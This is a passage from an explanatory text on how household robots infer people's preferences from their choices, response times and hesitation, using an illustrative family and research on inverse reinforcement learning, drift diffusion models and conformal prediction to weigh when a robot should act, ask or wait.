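| What the model gets wrong | What the robot can still reliably learn |
|---|---|
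| How consistent the person is (β) | How the person would rank all the ways of acting |
| The pattern of the person's errors, provided that they choose the best option most often | Which option is best |
| How much less the person values outcomes that come later | Neither |
| What the person's actions lead to | Neither |

A robot that assumes people always choose what they like best has no such margin. Its method tolerates none of these errors.

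Ana's and Luis's choices can be sorted by whether they meet the condition that people choose the best option most often. A week of roadworks, or a mug that Ana puts away absent-mindedly, does not change what she usually does, so its influence fades as the robot sees more of her choices. The glasses, the hot wash, the burnt toast and the biscuits are more serious because the most frequent choice is not the one the person would prefer, and further observation only strengthens the robot's wrong conclusion.

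Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that however small a robot's error about how people value later outcomes, there are preferences it will get badly wrong. The same holds for small errors about what actions lead to. In 2022 they had presumed that a nearly correct estimate of how people value later outcomes would give nearly correct preferences.

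Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too found a case in which a tiny error in the model of the person produces a huge error in the inferred preference. To construct it, however, they had to bias the person at exactly the actions that the robot had recorded, and real people are unlikely to go wrong in such an inconvenient way. Under more natural conditions they proved a limit:

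average squared error in the preferences ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error in the choice model

The error in the choice model is how far its probabilities are from the person's real choice probabilities. The constant c describes how sharply the person's choices point to one set of preferences. If c stays the same, halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the inferred preferences.

Hong and colleagues tested this on simulated people who overestimated their control over events or cared too little about the future. They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The players often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. The robot had to infer where they were trying to land, and its estimate kept improving as the researchers changed its model of the player from near-perfect to more like the real players.

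The two sets of results are compatible because Hong and colleagues tested cases with only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, while Skalse and Abate let a person attach any value to any event. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold when the possible preferences are more restricted. A builder can therefore gain some protection by limiting the robot to a short list of plausible preferences, but the list may leave out one that Ana has.

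The limit that Hong and colleagues proved does not apply to the full cupboard, because it requires choices to depend on preferences and Ana's did not. For a mug that could only go on the shelf, c is zero, so the formula puts no limit on the error.

Freedman and colleagues tested what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. In four small grid worlds, a simulated person picked the best route available to them, and the robot interpreted that choice using a different set of routes. The median loss was zero, because the mistake often did not change what the robot did. The average loss was 0.23 when the robot's set contained all the person's real options plus a better one that the person did not have. It rose to 2.06 when the set included a better option but lacked some of the real ones. The person's chosen route could then be the worst in the robot's set, which led the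 robot to infer the opposite of what the person wanted.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options. That would not have helped the robot in Ana's kitchen, which had already assumed one option too many. The advice works best when the person has at least two real options, because the options the robot considers then always include something worse than what the person chose. Ana had only one, because the cupboard was full. If she prefers the cupboard, every mug she is forced to put on the shelf makes the robot more confident that she prefers the shelf. If she does prefer the shelf, the same error makes the robot more confident of something true, and nobody will notice the error.

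### When the robot knows about the weakness

Irrational behaviour can also be informative. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight departures from perfect rationality, including optimism and short-sightedness, and gave the robot a correct model of each. In small random worlds, seven of the eight made preferences easier to infer than perfect rationality did, at least at some strengths.

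Their driving simulation shows why. A far-sighted driver merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they valued, so the robot learned almost nothing from watching. A short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake, while one who cared less merged normally, so the robot could tell them apart.

The same reasoning applies to Ana's biscuits. Suppose, for illustration, that eating them gives her 2 units of pleasure and 4 units of regret the next day, but late at night she counts tomorrow's feelings at only a third of their value. The regret then weighs 1.33, so she eats them. A robot that assumes she gives tomorrow its full weight will wrongly infer that her regret is below 2. If it knows she counts tomorrow at a third, it will correctly infer that her regret is below 6. If she had left the biscuits alone, the robot could have used that knowledge to infer that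 her regret was above 6, rather than just above 2.

Chan and colleagues also found that a robot that treats a biased person as merely inconsistent can do worse than one that ignores the person's behaviour and keeps its starting probabilities. Knowing the kind of bias was often enough, even when the robot had its strength wrong. So the designers may not need to know that Ana's factor is exactly a third, but they do need to know that she neglects tomorrow when she is tired. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, the robot cannot learn that just by watching her eat biscuits. Chan and colleagues could give their robot the correct bias because they had simulated the people.

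More recent work tries to infer specific weaknesses. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) use a person's actions to estimate what that person failed to notice. This could help a robot judge whether Luis finished the old milk because he didn't see the fresh carton hidden behind it. So far they have demonstrated the method on AI drivers in recorded traffic scenes, not on people at home.

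A person may also still be finding out what they like. Say Luis has been given a box of twelve teas and is trying them one by one. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who learns well enough that their average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. A robot observing such a person can simply assume that the latest choice is the best one. Its early guesses may be poor, but they improve as the person learns. However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee to recover how strongly the person prefers one option to another, so the robot may learn which tea to make for Luis but not how much he would mind getting a different one.

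Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that someone who always makes the best choice will still look random to an observer who sees less than they do. Ana's gold-rimmed visitors' mug may be an example. A low β may therefore partly reflect what the robot's camera has missed rather than inconsistency in the person's choices.

Rawat and Rust also describe what they believe is the largest published application of this kind of inference. It used 110 million trips to learn what Google Maps users want from a route, and improved the recommendations by 16–24%. That is good evidence that the approach works at scale. But a map already shows most of the alternative roads, whereas Ana's robot would have to work out the alternatives itself from a few hundred choices.

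### From one task to another

Even if a robot correctly estimates what a person wants in one chore, that estimate may not apply to the next. Brendan Hertel and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Lowell had people show a robot arm how to do household tasks, such as putting dishes in a dishwasher. The robot repeated each task, adjusting its movements over several interactions to learn how the person wanted it to move. It then tried to apply what it had learned to a new task, such as closing the dishwasher.

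ELSP's *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, the publisher's summary of a 2026 study, reports that preferences differed between people and between tasks. The preferred smoothness varied significantly with the task, and people wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had moved themselves.

The finding about smoothness casts doubt on the assumption, which the pizza-making robot also relied on, that people's own actions show how they want a robot to act. A person demonstrating a task is limited by their arms and patience, and may want something better from a machine. The study also suggests that a robot should not assume Ana's wishes about where things go carry over from one task to another. It does not show that those wishes are equally specific to each task, because it covered only short tasks with a robot arm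 and looked at how the robot moved.

Skalse and Abate prove that even a correct choice model cannot guarantee that inferred preferences will lead to good behaviour once the consequences of actions change. Several explanations may fit everything Ana does in one situation but imply different choices in the next. If she always puts plates away slowly, she may dislike noise or worry about chipping them. With plastic plates after Teo has gone to bed, the robot would need to go slowly only if her reason is noise.

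It therefore makes sense for the robot to record which person and task each preference came from. In a new task, it can still use the old estimate to set its starting probabilities, as long as they are weak enough for a few new observations to overturn.

### Checks before trusting an estimate

A builder can catch some of these errors by recording more than the choice. A sample language model prompt in *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) lists the time, object, starting place and destination of each move, such as a mug going from the cupboard to the coffee maker at 8.20. That may be enough to predict what the person will need moved next, which is the prompt's purpose. To infer a preference, the robot would also need to know which other mugs were clean and within reach.

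Ana's robot should record whether each alternative was free, reachable and visible, and mark anything it could not check as unknown, so that it can allow for the uncertainty. Suppose it never looked in the cupboard but assumes the cupboard is full on half of all days. The probability that Ana puts a mug on the shelf is then 87% if she prefers the shelf and 63% if she prefers the cupboard. Each mug on the shelf therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers the shelf by 1.36 instead of 2.72. The mug in the cupboard keeps its full weight, because there must have been room for it. The robot ends up 56% sure that Ana prefers the shelf, which is much closer to the correct 50% than to its original 95.3%.

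Another check is to estimate preferences from some days and see how well they predict choices on the others. The builder should hold out whole days, because choices on the same day often share a cause, such as a visitor or a full dishwasher. The held-out days should also include different conditions. If the cupboard is full on most of them, a robot that wrongly infers that Ana prefers the shelf will still predict most of her choices. Even varied days will not reveal that a choice comes from a habit or a nightly lapse rather than a preference, since both are easy to predict.

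For those, the builder can look for choices that flip when the circumstances change.

| Compare choices made | A flip may reveal | In this household |
|---|---|---|
| With the alternative free and with it blocked | No real alternative | Ana uses the cupboard whenever it has room. |
| Before and after a disruption | A habit | After the kitchen is repainted, Ana puts the glasses on a lower shelf. |
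| Before and after the person learns something | A mistake | Luis switches to the wool programme once Ana tells him that it spins. |
| During and after an unusual event | A one-off circumstance | Ana opens the window when the roadworks end. |
| Alone and in company | A wish to please somebody | Luis takes the good slice of toast when Teo is at school. |
| Earlier and later in the day | A lapse | Ana turns down biscuits at four and eats them at eleven. |

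The explanation beside a flip may be wrong. Ana may turn down biscuits at four because she has just had lunch. A circumstance can also coincide with a choice without causing it. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot learned to pull a book from a shelf in one of two directions, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the training examples, each direction happened to occur more often with a particular background colour, which misled the robot. Removing the examples responsible for its failures raised its success rate to 84%.

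If two things always occur together, a robot cannot learn from choices alone which one mattered to the person. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) addresses this by using people's reasons as well as their choices. In some of its tests, the preferred result always appears with one floor colour during training, so the choices could equally reflect a preference for that colour. If the person gives a reason, the robot can learn which of the two mattered.

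A person's aims can also determine which choices the robot sees. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes this problem for chatbots, whose users' goals influence both what they ask and which answer they prefer. Something similar happens at home if Ana orders takeaway only when she is exhausted and then leaves the boxes on the table. The robot has never seen her deal with takeaway boxes when she wasn't exhausted, so it has no basis for concluding that she likes them left out.

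Testing too many circumstances on too little data can also mislead the builder. Among twenty details of five mornings, one or two will probably distinguish the cupboard mug from the others by chance. A few new choices made with both options open are more useful than a long search through the old ones. If Ana puts the next three mugs on the shelf while the cupboard has room, the robot's estimate will return to 95.3%, this time with good reason.

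## What a person's hesitation does and does not reveal

When a household robot offers Luis tea or coffee, he says "tea" at once. When it offers him tea or cocoa, he thinks for several seconds and then says "tea". He chooses the same drink both times, but most people would guess that he likes cocoa better than coffee. The robot could draw the same conclusion by timing his answers, which takes no extra effort from him. However, people also hesitate for many reasons unrelated to what they want.

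### How the drift diffusion model works

Psychologists most often explain response times with the drift diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff published in 1978. It describes how someone chooses between two options.

When the robot asks "tea or cocoa?", Luis needs time to hear and understand the question before he decides, and time to speak afterward. The model combines these two delays into his non-decision time, which does not depend on how much he likes either drink.

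In between, he weighs the two drinks. The model represents this as a running tally that starts at zero. Evidence arrives moment by moment, such as a memory of how sweet the last cocoa was, and pushes the tally towards one drink or the other. The evidence is noisy, so the tally wanders, but on average it drifts towards the drink he prefers, and it drifts faster if his preference is strong. He chooses a drink when the tally gets far enough from zero on that drink's side, a distance called his decision threshold. A cautious person has a high threshold, so they take longer, but a stray bit of evidence is less likely to mislead them.

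Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use two formulas that follow from this model. If u is the strength of the preference and a is the threshold, then:

chance of choosing the favourite = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2au))

average decision time = (a ÷ u) × tanh(au)

The function tanh rises from zero and levels off at one. For a weak preference, tanh(au) is almost equal to au, so the average decision time is close to a², the maximum, which it reaches when the person is indifferent between the options. For a strong preference, tanh(au) is almost one, so the average decision time is about a ÷ u seconds, and doubling the strength of the preference halves it. A slow decision therefore suggests a weak preference.

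The table shows what the formulas predict for Ana if her threshold is 1 and her non-decision time is 0.4 seconds (illustrative numbers).

| Strength of preference (u) | How often Ana picks her favourite | Average decision time | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (she has no favourite) | 1.00 s | 1.40 s |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 s | 1.32 s |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 s | 1.16 s |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 s | 0.88 s |
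| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 s | 0.65 s |

As the strength of Ana's preference, u, rises from 0 to 0.5, her choices change a lot but her decision time hardly changes. As u rises from 2 to 4, she decides twice as fast, but her choices hardly change because she already picks her favourite nearly every time. Decision time is therefore most useful when her preference is strong, because her choices no longer show how strong it is.

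These times are averages, and single decisions vary widely, so a single long pause is very weak evidence. In the model, Ana's decision time averages 0.76 seconds when u is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.58 seconds. The robot would need to time about 50 answers to the same question to tell from the times alone whether she had any preference.

### What response times add to choices

People read each other's pauses in roughly this way. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, showed 415 people videos of someone choosing between two bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. The viewers rated how strongly that person preferred the chosen item, from 0 to 50, and their ratings fell by about 2.9 points for each extra second. In a second experiment, viewers used the pauses to predict a choice between two items they had never seen the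 person compare, as in the cocoa example. They also gave the pauses less weight if they knew the person was being careless. Because the researchers staged the delays, the experiments show how people interpret a pause, not whether they interpret it correctly.

In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* (Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues, 2024), 16 people repeatedly chose how to split points between themselves and somebody else. Then 46 observers watched 12 of each person's decisions and estimated which split that person liked best. When the observers saw only how long each decision took, their estimates had a correlation of 0.41 with the true preferences, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they saw only the choices, the correlation was 0.84. It was also 0.84 when they saw both, so the times added nothing for observers who already had the choices.

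The observers did not use all the information in the response times. A drift diffusion model fitted to the times alone produced estimates that correlated at 0.83 with estimates from the choices, so software may learn more from response times than people do. Li and colleagues tested this with three datasets of real people's choices and response times. They fitted the model to each participant, then simulated a learner with a limited total time to ask questions and find that participant's favourite option. On all three datasets, the learner made fewer mistakes when it used response times as well as choices. The improvement came mainly from strong preferences, as the table for Ana would suggest, and response times added little for weak ones.

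Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, proved a similar result mathematically. As preferences get stronger, error grows exponentially for a method that uses only choices, but much more slowly for their method, which also uses response times. They confirmed the advantage in experiments that included preferences between images. Both groups tested their methods on answers that were at least partly simulated. Li and colleagues' simulated people also decided exactly as the drift diffusion model describes, which makes them easier to learn from than a real family.

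Response times can also help the robot tell whether Ana has a mild preference for the open shelf that she follows reliably or a strong one that she often goes against. Her choices alone could not show this, because both explanations predict the same choices. The probability that she chooses her favourite follows the same formula as in the robot's earlier choice model, with β equal to twice the threshold. The average response times differ, however. Ana would take 2.08 seconds to decide with a mild preference and a high threshold (u = 1/3, a = 1.5), and 0.23 seconds with a strong preference and a low threshold (u = 1, a = 0.5).

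Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that response times can separate the threshold from the strength of the preference even when the answers come from many anonymous people. They tested their method on 98 people who chose between money now and more money later. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its estimate of the average preference scored 0.998, a small gain over the score of about 0.994 from choices alone. The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, but Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may in practice vary between people and over time.

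### Why Luis looks indifferent

Suppose that Ana and Luis both prefer tea to cocoa, with the same strength (u = 1). Ana's threshold is 1 and her non-decision time is 0.4 seconds, as before. Luis is more cautious, with a threshold of 1.6, and needs 0.7 seconds to take in the question and speak. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

| | Ana | Luis |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 1.16 s | 2.17 s |
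| How often they pick their favourite | 88% | 96% |
| Estimate from choices alone (2au) | 2 | 3.2 |
| Li and colleagues' estimate from choices and times (u ÷ a) | 1 | 0.63 |
| Estimate that combines the two rows above (u) | 1 | 1 |

If the robot assumes that Luis has Ana's threshold and non-decision time, the longest average response time it can predict is 1.4 seconds, for someone with no preference. Luis takes 2.17 seconds, so the robot's best guess is that he is indifferent. It may then bring whichever drink is easier to make, even though he picks his favourite more reliably than Ana does.

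Correcting only for his non-decision time would not help, because the remaining 1.47 seconds are still longer than Ana's average decision time could ever be. Correcting only for his threshold would help, but the robot would still estimate his preference at 0.75 instead of 1.

The same mistake can make a weak preference look strong. On a school morning, Ana may be in such a hurry that her threshold drops to 0.4. She then decides in 0.15 seconds on average and picks the option she prefers only 69% of the time. A robot that assumes her usual threshold of 1 will infer from her speed that her preference is more than six times as strong as it is.

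Without assuming a threshold, Li and colleagues' method counts each choice of one option as +1 and each choice of the other as −1, then divides the average by the average decision time. The result is u ÷ a, the strength of the preference divided by the threshold. This is good enough to rank one person's options, because that person's threshold affects all of them equally, but it can't be used to compare people. For example, Luis's preference about his tea is weaker than Ana's by this measure, even though it is stronger when judged by their choices alone.

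This limitation comes from the estimator, and response times can be used in ways that avoid it. Li and colleagues also describe a formula from Xiang Chiong and colleagues that multiplies the two estimates, halves the result and takes the square root. The threshold cancels out, which leaves u. In Li and colleagues' simulations, however, this formula identified a person's favourite less consistently. It also assumes that Ana and Luis are equally sensitive to differences between drinks. In Gates and colleagues' version of the model, drift speed is the difference in utility multiplied by the person's sensitivity to it, so even a perfect estimate of the drift would not show which of the two cared more.

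Luis's settings are invented, but older people do tend to differ from younger ones in this way. Theisen, Lerche and colleagues (2020), in *Age differences in diffusion model parameters*, combined data from 1,503 people in two groups, with average ages of about 21 and 70. The older group's average threshold was 0.73 standard deviations higher, and its average non-decision time was 1.67 standard deviations longer. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average older person has a higher threshold than about 77% of younger people and a longer non-decision time than about 95%. The researchers found signs of publication bias, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

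Von Krause, Radev and Voss (2022), in *Mental speed is high until age 60*, found the same pattern in 1.2 million people. Responses began to slow as early as age 20, but until about 60 this was because people became more cautious and had longer non-decision times. Their mental speed declined only after that. At 74, Luis may be slower for all three reasons. A decline in mental speed is particularly hard to allow for because it slows the drift, and so looks just like a weaker preference.

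These studies measured simple decisions. In Theisen and colleagues' data, for example, people judged which of two patches was brighter, whether they had seen a word before, or whether a string of letters was a word. Caution and slow speech probably affect a choice of drink too, but the effect could be much larger or smaller. Age is only a rough guide to how long any one person takes, so a robot should measure Luis's usual time instead of estimating it from his age.

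The options on offer also affect how long a person takes to choose, which can mislead a robot. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, criticised researchers for concluding that a type of choice was intuitive because people made it quickly. In one of their experiments, people took 2.8 seconds to choose the selfish of two ways to divide money and 3.1 seconds to choose the generous one. This difference need not mean that selfishness comes naturally, because the experiment contained more cases in which participants clearly preferred the selfish option. The difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for how strongly each person preferred one option to the other. In another experiment, they could reproduce, remove or reverse such a pattern by changing how much generosity cost.

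When Luis is slow to choose tea over cocoa, his hesitation reflects how he compares the two drinks. If the robot stores only that he was slow to choose tea, it may conclude that he is starting to like tea less, when tea and cocoa may both be his favourites.

### A pause in the kitchen

Researchers in a laboratory know which two options a person is comparing and when they first saw them. If Ana stands in front of the open fridge for half a minute, a household robot doesn't know what she is comparing, when she started, or whether she is deciding anything at all. The drift diffusion model was originally meant for decisions that take less than 1.5 seconds on average. Theisen and colleagues report that it also works for tasks that take several seconds, but that is still much shorter than half a minute.

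Suppose the robot holds out a mug of tea to Luis, who starts to reach for it and stops partway. He could have many reasons for stopping, and most of them have nothing to do with his preference.

| Why Luis may have stopped | What the robot could check |
|---|---|
| He isn't sure that he wants tea. | Has he turned towards another drink? |
| Something has distracted him. | Did the phone ring, or did Teo call him? |
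| His shoulder hurts. | Does he also stop when he reaches for things he certainly wants? |
| He has a movement disorder. | Does the delay affect other movements too? |
| He is being polite. | Is Ana still without a drink? |
| The robot's arm frightens him. | Does he reach more freely when the mug is on the table? |
| He is waiting for the robot. | Is the robot's arm still moving? |

Pain is a likely cause of delay in this household, as Luis can no longer raise his arm to the top shelf. In the model, pain adds to his non-decision time. If it always added half a second, the robot could learn to subtract it, but a bad shoulder may add no delay in one position and several seconds in another. A movement disorder such as Parkinson's disease raises the same difficulty. With such a disorder, Luis could know immediately that he wants the mug and still be unable to start moving his hand.

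Fear and politeness are harder to detect, because they may also affect what he says. If the arm frightens him, he may tell the robot that he doesn't want tea to make it go away. If he thinks Ana should have the first cup, he may say the same. The robot would then have a slow answer and a spoken refusal that seem to confirm each other, and both would be misleading about whether he wants tea.

### Measuring hesitation from movement, faces and speech

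Xiong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Vision-Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues*, used a camera to measure hesitation while ten people assembled a gearbox from parts that a robot arm handed them. Their system counts a person as hesitating whenever they are working with the robot, the current step is unfinished, and their hand is moving more slowly than a set speed. The hesitation score is the share of the collaboration that they spend in this state:

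hesitation = time with the hand nearly still ÷ total time working with the robot

The formula is easy to understand and needs no sensors on the body, but it also counts the time a person spends waiting for the robot. If the robot takes ten seconds to hand Luis his mug, and he holds his hand out still for six of them, his score is 0.6, even though he has wanted the mug all along. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a robot could respond to more hesitation with a slower or smoother handover, but a slower one would make Luis wait longer and raise his score again. Someone with a tremor could have the opposite problem, because their hand might never be still enough to count as hesitating.

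Xiong and colleagues compared their measurements with signals from the body. In one interaction they describe in detail, hesitation coincided with changes in skin conductance and muscle activity, but these changes also occurred at other times. They also calculated a workload score that combines hesitation with four other measures, and found a significant relationship between the score and heart activity in seven of nine participants. They do not report how strong the relationship was, or whether a higher score went with a faster or slower heartbeat. Because the score includes those other measures, this result does not show that the hesitation measure is accurate. The participants were 21.6 years old on average and all worked at the same bench, so the speed limit that suited them might not suit Luis.

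A person who stops mid-reach can also be signaling to someone else. Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts*, studied how people use hesitation to settle who goes first when two of them want the same thing. They used the features of these movements to design hesitation gestures that could let a robot show a person it is ready to give way. The research is relevant to interpreting people's hesitation, although it was not meant to detect it. If Luis and the robot both reach for the kettle and Luis stops, he is probably letting the robot go first and may still want the kettle.

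Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues (2026), in *Dance2Hesitate*, add that people use hesitation to show uncertainty or soften a commitment. They recorded 14 dancers acting out slight, significant and extreme hesitation as they reached for a tower of wooden blocks. These recordings could help a robot express hesitation clearly, but they are less suitable for teaching it to recognise hesitation in others, because Luis does not perform his pauses for an audience.

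Kumar, Mishra and Lone (2026) write in *Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* that people who are in two minds about doing something have no consistent facial expression, and that the signs are scattered across their words, voice and timing. Their system combines such signs and scored 0.731 on a standard set of test videos, where a perfect score is 1. An earlier system scored 0.694.

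Kumar and colleagues also point out that speech recognition software deletes some hesitations from its transcripts. If Luis says "er... well... yes", the robot may store only "yes". Their system recovers part of the lost information from the gaps between the software's speech timestamps. A household robot that keeps transcripts of answers should keep these timestamps too.

*Knowledge-Guided Multimodal Reasoning over Interacting Streams for Video-Level Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) gives a language model a list of signs to look for, including sighs, shrugs, cut-off words and phrases such as "I think". It tells the model to judge them against the person's baseline, and treats a contradiction between two signals, such as Luis saying "yes" while shaking his head, as the strongest sign.

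Even an obvious "um" may have nothing to do with what a person wants. *Automatic Identification of Non-Meaningful Body-Movements and What It Reveals About Humans* (2017) summarises research on why people stumble over their words, including one study that found the length of what people were about to say accounted for 77% of the variation in their stumbles, and another that found people stumbled more on unfamiliar topics. If a robot asks Luis, "How would you like me to organise the kitchen?", he might hesitate because the question is unusual and needs a long answer. A pause after "Shall I put the mug here?" would be easier to interpret, because that question gives him less reason to stumble.

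None of these studies tested its measure on people doing chores at home. Hesitation is harder to measure in a kitchen than at a laboratory bench because people turn their backs to the camera, talk over each other and do several things at once. Until someone tests these measures in homes, a household robot should treat a high hesitation score only as a hint that something may be wrong.

### When nobody objects

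A robot can also misread a pause as agreement. Suppose it tells Luis it will throw away the newspapers on his armchair, hears nothing for two seconds and goes ahead.

Luis may not have had time to object. Suppose he wants to keep the newspapers as much as he prefers tea to cocoa, so that u is again 1. With the same threshold and non-decision time as before, he would still be silent after two seconds 45% of the time, compared with 9% for Ana. In the drift diffusion model, late answers are as likely to be objections as early ones, so a robot that waited only two seconds would miss nearly half of Luis's objections. To catch 95% of answers, it would have to wait 2.3 seconds for Ana and 4.2 seconds for Luis. A single time limit for the whole household would therefore miss a larger share of Luis's objections than of his daughter's.

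Silence does not mean yes, however long the robot waits, because the person may not have heard the robot or may think there is no point in arguing with it. How much the robot can learn from silence depends on how often someone who minds would stay silent.

As an illustration, suppose that before the robot speaks, it estimates an 80% chance that Luis doesn't mind losing the newspapers. Suppose also that he would stay silent 90% of the time if he didn't mind and 60% of the time if he did. His silence should then raise the estimate to 86%. But if the robot's designers assume that someone who minds would stay silent only 5% of the time, the same silence raises the estimate to 99%, and the difference is due entirely to their assumption.

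The error gets worse if the robot counts every silence as new evidence. After 20 mornings without an objection, even the more careful version of this calculation would make it more than 99.9% sure that Luis didn't mind. That would be justified only if he decided afresh each morning whether to speak up. But he may be someone who never complains, since he already puts up with the loud radio at breakfast. If so, he would have been silent on all 20 mornings whether or not he minded, and the robot has learned little since the first.

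People also can't object to something they haven't noticed. Luis said nothing when the robot carried his walking stick into the hall, because the stick was behind him. Silence should count as evidence only if the robot has good reason to think the person knew what it was doing, had time to respond, and felt free to say no. The last is very hard for a robot to establish, so the robot should not rely on silence for anything the household could not easily undo.

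### Responding to a pause

A robot that uses response times should first learn how long each person usually takes. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares response times only within groups of similar answers, such as those one person gave in one session. It uses only their order from fastest to slowest, so one very long pause has little effect on the result. In tests with simulated response times, the method needed 61–83% as much data to perform as well as a method that used choices alone.

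So 2.2 seconds is an ordinary response time for Luis but a slow one for Ana. With the numbers used above, she would take longer than that only about once in 16 answers. The robot should compare each response time with those for similar questions, since choosing a drink and choosing a birthday present take different amounts of time. It should also favour recent answers. If Luis has slept badly or started a new medicine, his response times from an hour ago are a better baseline than those from last month.

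The robot should look for other evidence before it interprets an unusually long pause as doubt. It can most easily check its own actions, because it already tracks whether its arm is still moving or in the way. It can then consider whether something interrupted the person, where they are looking, what they have said and, if the law on emotion recognition permits it, their face and tone of voice. If these signs conflict, the robot should not average them into a single hesitation score, because the average could hide a good reason to ask again, such as a "yes" said with a shake of the head.

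The robot can respond to a pause by slowing down or asking, whatever the cause. If Luis stops with his hand in mid-air, it can hold the mug still and ask, "Do you want this now?" That works whether he has changed his mind, his shoulder hurts or he was waiting for the robot's arm to stop. But slowing down must not create a new danger. If the robot is supporting Luis as he stands up, it has to keep supporting him while it asks.

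The question should be short, and Luis should be able to answer it by nodding or pointing. Each question interrupts him, so the robot has to weigh whether to ask, but it should never treat his pause as permission just to avoid asking. If he says nothing about the newspapers, the robot should leave them on the armchair.

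## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

A robot can decide whether to act, ask or leave something alone by estimating what each option is worth to the household and choosing the best one. Asking about every mug would quickly become tiresome, while a robot that touched nothing without permission would keep Luis's newspapers safe but leave most of the housework to the family.

Suppose an action that Ana wants is worth 1 to her, an action she doesn't want costs her C, and a question costs her q in time and attention. The robot's confidence that she wants the action is p. Assume that she answers truthfully, and that the robot does nothing if she says no. Then:

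value of acting = p − (1 − p) × C

value of asking = p − q

value of leaving it alone = 0

A question always costs q, but it prevents the loss of C whenever the robot would have been wrong. Acting is therefore better than asking only when (1 − p) × C is smaller than q, which means:

p > 1 − q ÷ C

The table shows what the robot should do at different levels of confidence if q is 0.2. (All the costs are illustrative.)

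| Action | Cost if wrong (C) | Leave it alone | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straighten a cushion | 0.1 | Below 9% | Never | Above 9% |
| Put away a mug | 0.5 | Below 20% | 20% to 60% | Above 60% |
| Throw away a box of papers | 50 | Below 20% | 20% to 99.6% | Above 99.6% |
| Take a walking stick to the hall | 1,000 | Below 20% | 20% to 99.98% | Above 99.98% |

Once the robot has seen Ana choose the open shelf often enough when the cupboard had room, it is 95.3% sure that she prefers the shelf. Suppose it is equally sure that she wants a box of old papers thrown away. Asking is worth 0.75 in either case. Putting the mug on the shelf is worth 0.93, so the robot should put it away without asking. Throwing out the box is worth −1.40, so the robot should ask.

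Nobody can say exactly how much losing a box of papers would harm Ana, but a rough estimate is enough. The robot would need 99.2% confidence to act if C were 25, and 99.8% if C were 100. Its confidence is only 95.3%, so it should ask in either case.

Defining p correctly matters more. The robot's choice model gives a 95.3% chance that Ana prefers the shelf, but only a 71% chance that she will put her next mug there. If her exceptions are lapses, the robot should use 95.3%. If she has reasons the robot can't see, such as keeping one mug for visitors, the right figure is closer to 71%. Both are above 60%, so the robot can put the mug away without knowing why she makes exceptions.

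### When the robot is too sure

Suppose the robot watched Ana throw away four of five similar boxes and, with the consistency parameter β set at 1, became 95.3% sure that she wants such boxes thrown away. With β set at 3, it would have been 99.99% sure, as with the mugs, and would have thrown out the sixth box without asking. If 95.3% is the correct figure, throwing the box out is worse than asking by 2.15 on average, more than twice what Ana gains when the robot makes the right choice about a box.

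The same mistake about mugs would not change what the robot does, because it would put the mug away at either level of confidence. Even when the cupboard was usually full and the robot's confidence should have been 50% instead of 95.3%, acting was only 0.05 worse than asking. Overconfidence from full cupboards, habits and the like therefore does most of its harm where a wrong action has serious consequences.

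High confidence is also hard to check. The 99.6% threshold requires an error rate below 0.4%. To be 95% sure that a robot meets it, someone would have to see the robot judge about 750 boxes in a row correctly, which is more than any household has.

### Confidence that a builder can check

For more common decisions, builders can use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable scores into a list of options with a known chance of containing the right one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that plan with a language model. In this system, called KnowNo, the model proposes four next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five.

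Before using the robot, the builders collect several hundred example situations, label the right step in each, and record the model's score for that step. They find the cut-off that the right step reached in, say, 85% of the examples, with a small correction for the limited sample. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that reaches the cut-off. If only one does, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

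Suppose a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the worktop, and Ana tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave. If the plastic bowl scores 0.5, the metal one 0.3 and the cut-off is 0.2 (illustrative numbers), the robot keeps both options and asks which she means, whereas a robot that took the highest score would never ask.

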